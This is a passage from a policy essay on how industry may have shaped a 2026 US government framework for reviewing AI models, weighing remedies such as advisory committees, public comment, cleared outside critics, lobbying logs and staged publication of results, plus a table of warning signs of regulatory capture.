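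The study found that final rules tended to move in the direction business commenters wanted, but it found no such pattern for other commenters. Businesses sent more than half of the comments, and their influence appeared to grow as their share rose.

This shows an association, and part of it may be harmless. If a company points out that a safety device doesn't fit a certain type of train, the agency should change the rule. The study also covers fairly obscure rules, and a well-known one would attract more attention from politicians and the press. Marissa Golden's earlier, smaller study of 11 rules at three agencies found that businesses sent most of the comments at two of the agencies but had no undue influence on the results.

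Both studies begin when an agency publishes a proposal, so they miss what happens before. A 2011 study by Wagner and two colleagues examined that earlier stage, using the files on 90 federal rules about toxic air pollution. Before the proposals came out, industry had on average more than 100 times as many recorded contacts with the agency as public-interest groups did. This is the closest parallel to the AI framework, since AI companies commented on a draft of the framework that nobody else could see. The pollution rules at least went to public comment afterwards.

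### Remedies and the time they take

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to groups that include outsiders and that officials set up or use to get collective advice. Such a group's membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view. The agency normally has to announce meetings at least 15 days ahead, let the public attend and make the papers available. A standing group of executives and officials, like the one under discussion in May, would probably have had to follow these rules.

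The Act probably did not cover the August briefing, because it excludes meetings at which officials simply inform companies or hear each one's separate views. The July edits are less clear. Three companies that submit a single set of edits are giving something like collective advice, but a court would also ask whether officials had organised them as a group. The Act has other gaps. It does not apply to the CIA, agencies can close meetings that deal with classified matters, and courts disagree about whether anyone can sue over a committee's unbalanced membership. Choosing members and approving a charter usually takes months, so a committee could not have met the order's 60-day deadline, but it could advise on later versions of the framework.

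Public comment would be quicker. Officials could publish the unclassified criteria, take comments for 30 days and spend two weeks answering them. They could use an interim version during those six weeks, so the process would not delay any model. The law requires this procedure for most binding rules but probably not for a voluntary framework, so the administration would have to choose to use it. The 2006 study suggests that comments alone would not bring balance, because companies would send most of them.

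In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger remedy, which was to give a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat at the regulator's negotiations with the company, and the same power to take the company to court. The regulator would then find it hard to make a quiet deal with the company. Companies might try to win over the group as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

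Funding these groups is the obvious difficulty. California already makes utilities pay the costs of consumer groups that contribute substantially to decisions about electricity prices. For AI, three groups with two specialists each, at the $300,000 per person assumed earlier, would cost $1.8 million a year, or 5% of the estimated $36 million for testing. The money should come from the same pool as the testers' pay, so that developers can't choose their critics. Because a third party with a right to sue could delay a release for months, it would be better to give these groups the information and the seat but let them challenge only the reviewer's general rules in court.

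Outside critics also couldn't see classified results without security clearances, which can take six months or more to obtain. The government would need to clear a standing panel of perhaps ten critics in advance. The court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance offers a precedent. Since 2015 it has had to keep a list of at least five outsiders, eligible for clearances, who can argue before it in important cases. Two panel members could read each draft finding while the last tests were running and submit a written objection within three days, which would add almost no time to a 30-day review. Someone other than the reviewer or a developer would have to choose the panel's members, or it would only add more people with the same outlook.

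Logging contacts is the easiest remedy. At the Federal Communications Commission, anyone who lobbies officials in person about a pending rule must normally file a public summary within two business days. An entry for the AI framework might have read: "28 July, three developers, joint edits to the access rules". Writing it would take a few minutes. Routine technical calls during a test don't each need a public entry, but the reviewer should keep a record of them that an inspector can see. The log should also list the meeting requests that officials refused, so that readers can see whom they turned away.

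Delaying publication gives developers time to fix dangerous flaws. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days before they reveal a weakness. That is too long to withhold all the results of an AI review, since developers such as Anthropic replace their top models in less time. Without delaying the launch, the reviewer could publish its conclusion on the day of release, its methods and scores after 30 days, and the details of any safeguard bypass only once the developer has fixed it.

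Freedom-of-information requests are a poor substitute for planned publication. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal backlog reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that the Education Department took 171 days on average to answer even simple requests. Protect Democracy waited 84 days for its request to be refused, the same length of time that Fable 5 had been Anthropic's top public model.

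### Warning signs

Outsiders rarely see regulatory capture directly. They can see the signs below, or could with a contact log, but each sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer adopts a developer's proposed threshold unchanged | The developer had the best data | Records of whether officials tested other thresholds |
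| No review ever changes a release | Developers fix problems before they submit | Dated lists of changes after each finding; whether testers catch weaknesses planted in a practice model |
| Officials meet only a few large companies | Only those companies have models that qualify | Refused requests for meetings, and whether the rules affect anyone else |
| A rule changes soon after a private meeting | The company made a good argument, or the change was already planned | Drafts from before and after, with written reasons |
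| The reviewer stops publishing results | The findings have become too dangerous | A cleared critic's opinion; whether reassuring results still appear |
| Many testers leave to work for developers | Few other employers need their skills | Whether people who later left had judged those developers' models more leniently than their colleagues did |

Some of these signs were present in the United States in 2026. Officials showed the framework to a small group of companies, and CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations. Nvidia's contact with officials is another possible sign of capture, but the easiest to read too much into. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open-source AI, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick in the week before the August meeting, and the framework turned out to exempt open models. Huang may have persuaded them, but the administration may also have planned the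 exemption for months, and a voluntary American framework could do little about Chinese open-weight models anyway. A draft from early July would help show which explanation is right.

The second sign was absent, since the government held back models. That counts against developers having controlled the whole process. They may still have influenced the rules, because a reviewer can be harsh to one company while applying a standard that the industry wrote.

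Much of the missing evidence is probably in the late-July draft, the three companies' edits and the text of 31 July. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on 6 October that two Democratic senators had asked the administration about the industry's influence on the framework. From January, when Democrats take control of Congress, its committees could subpoena these documents, and someone with the right clearance could compare them in an afternoon.
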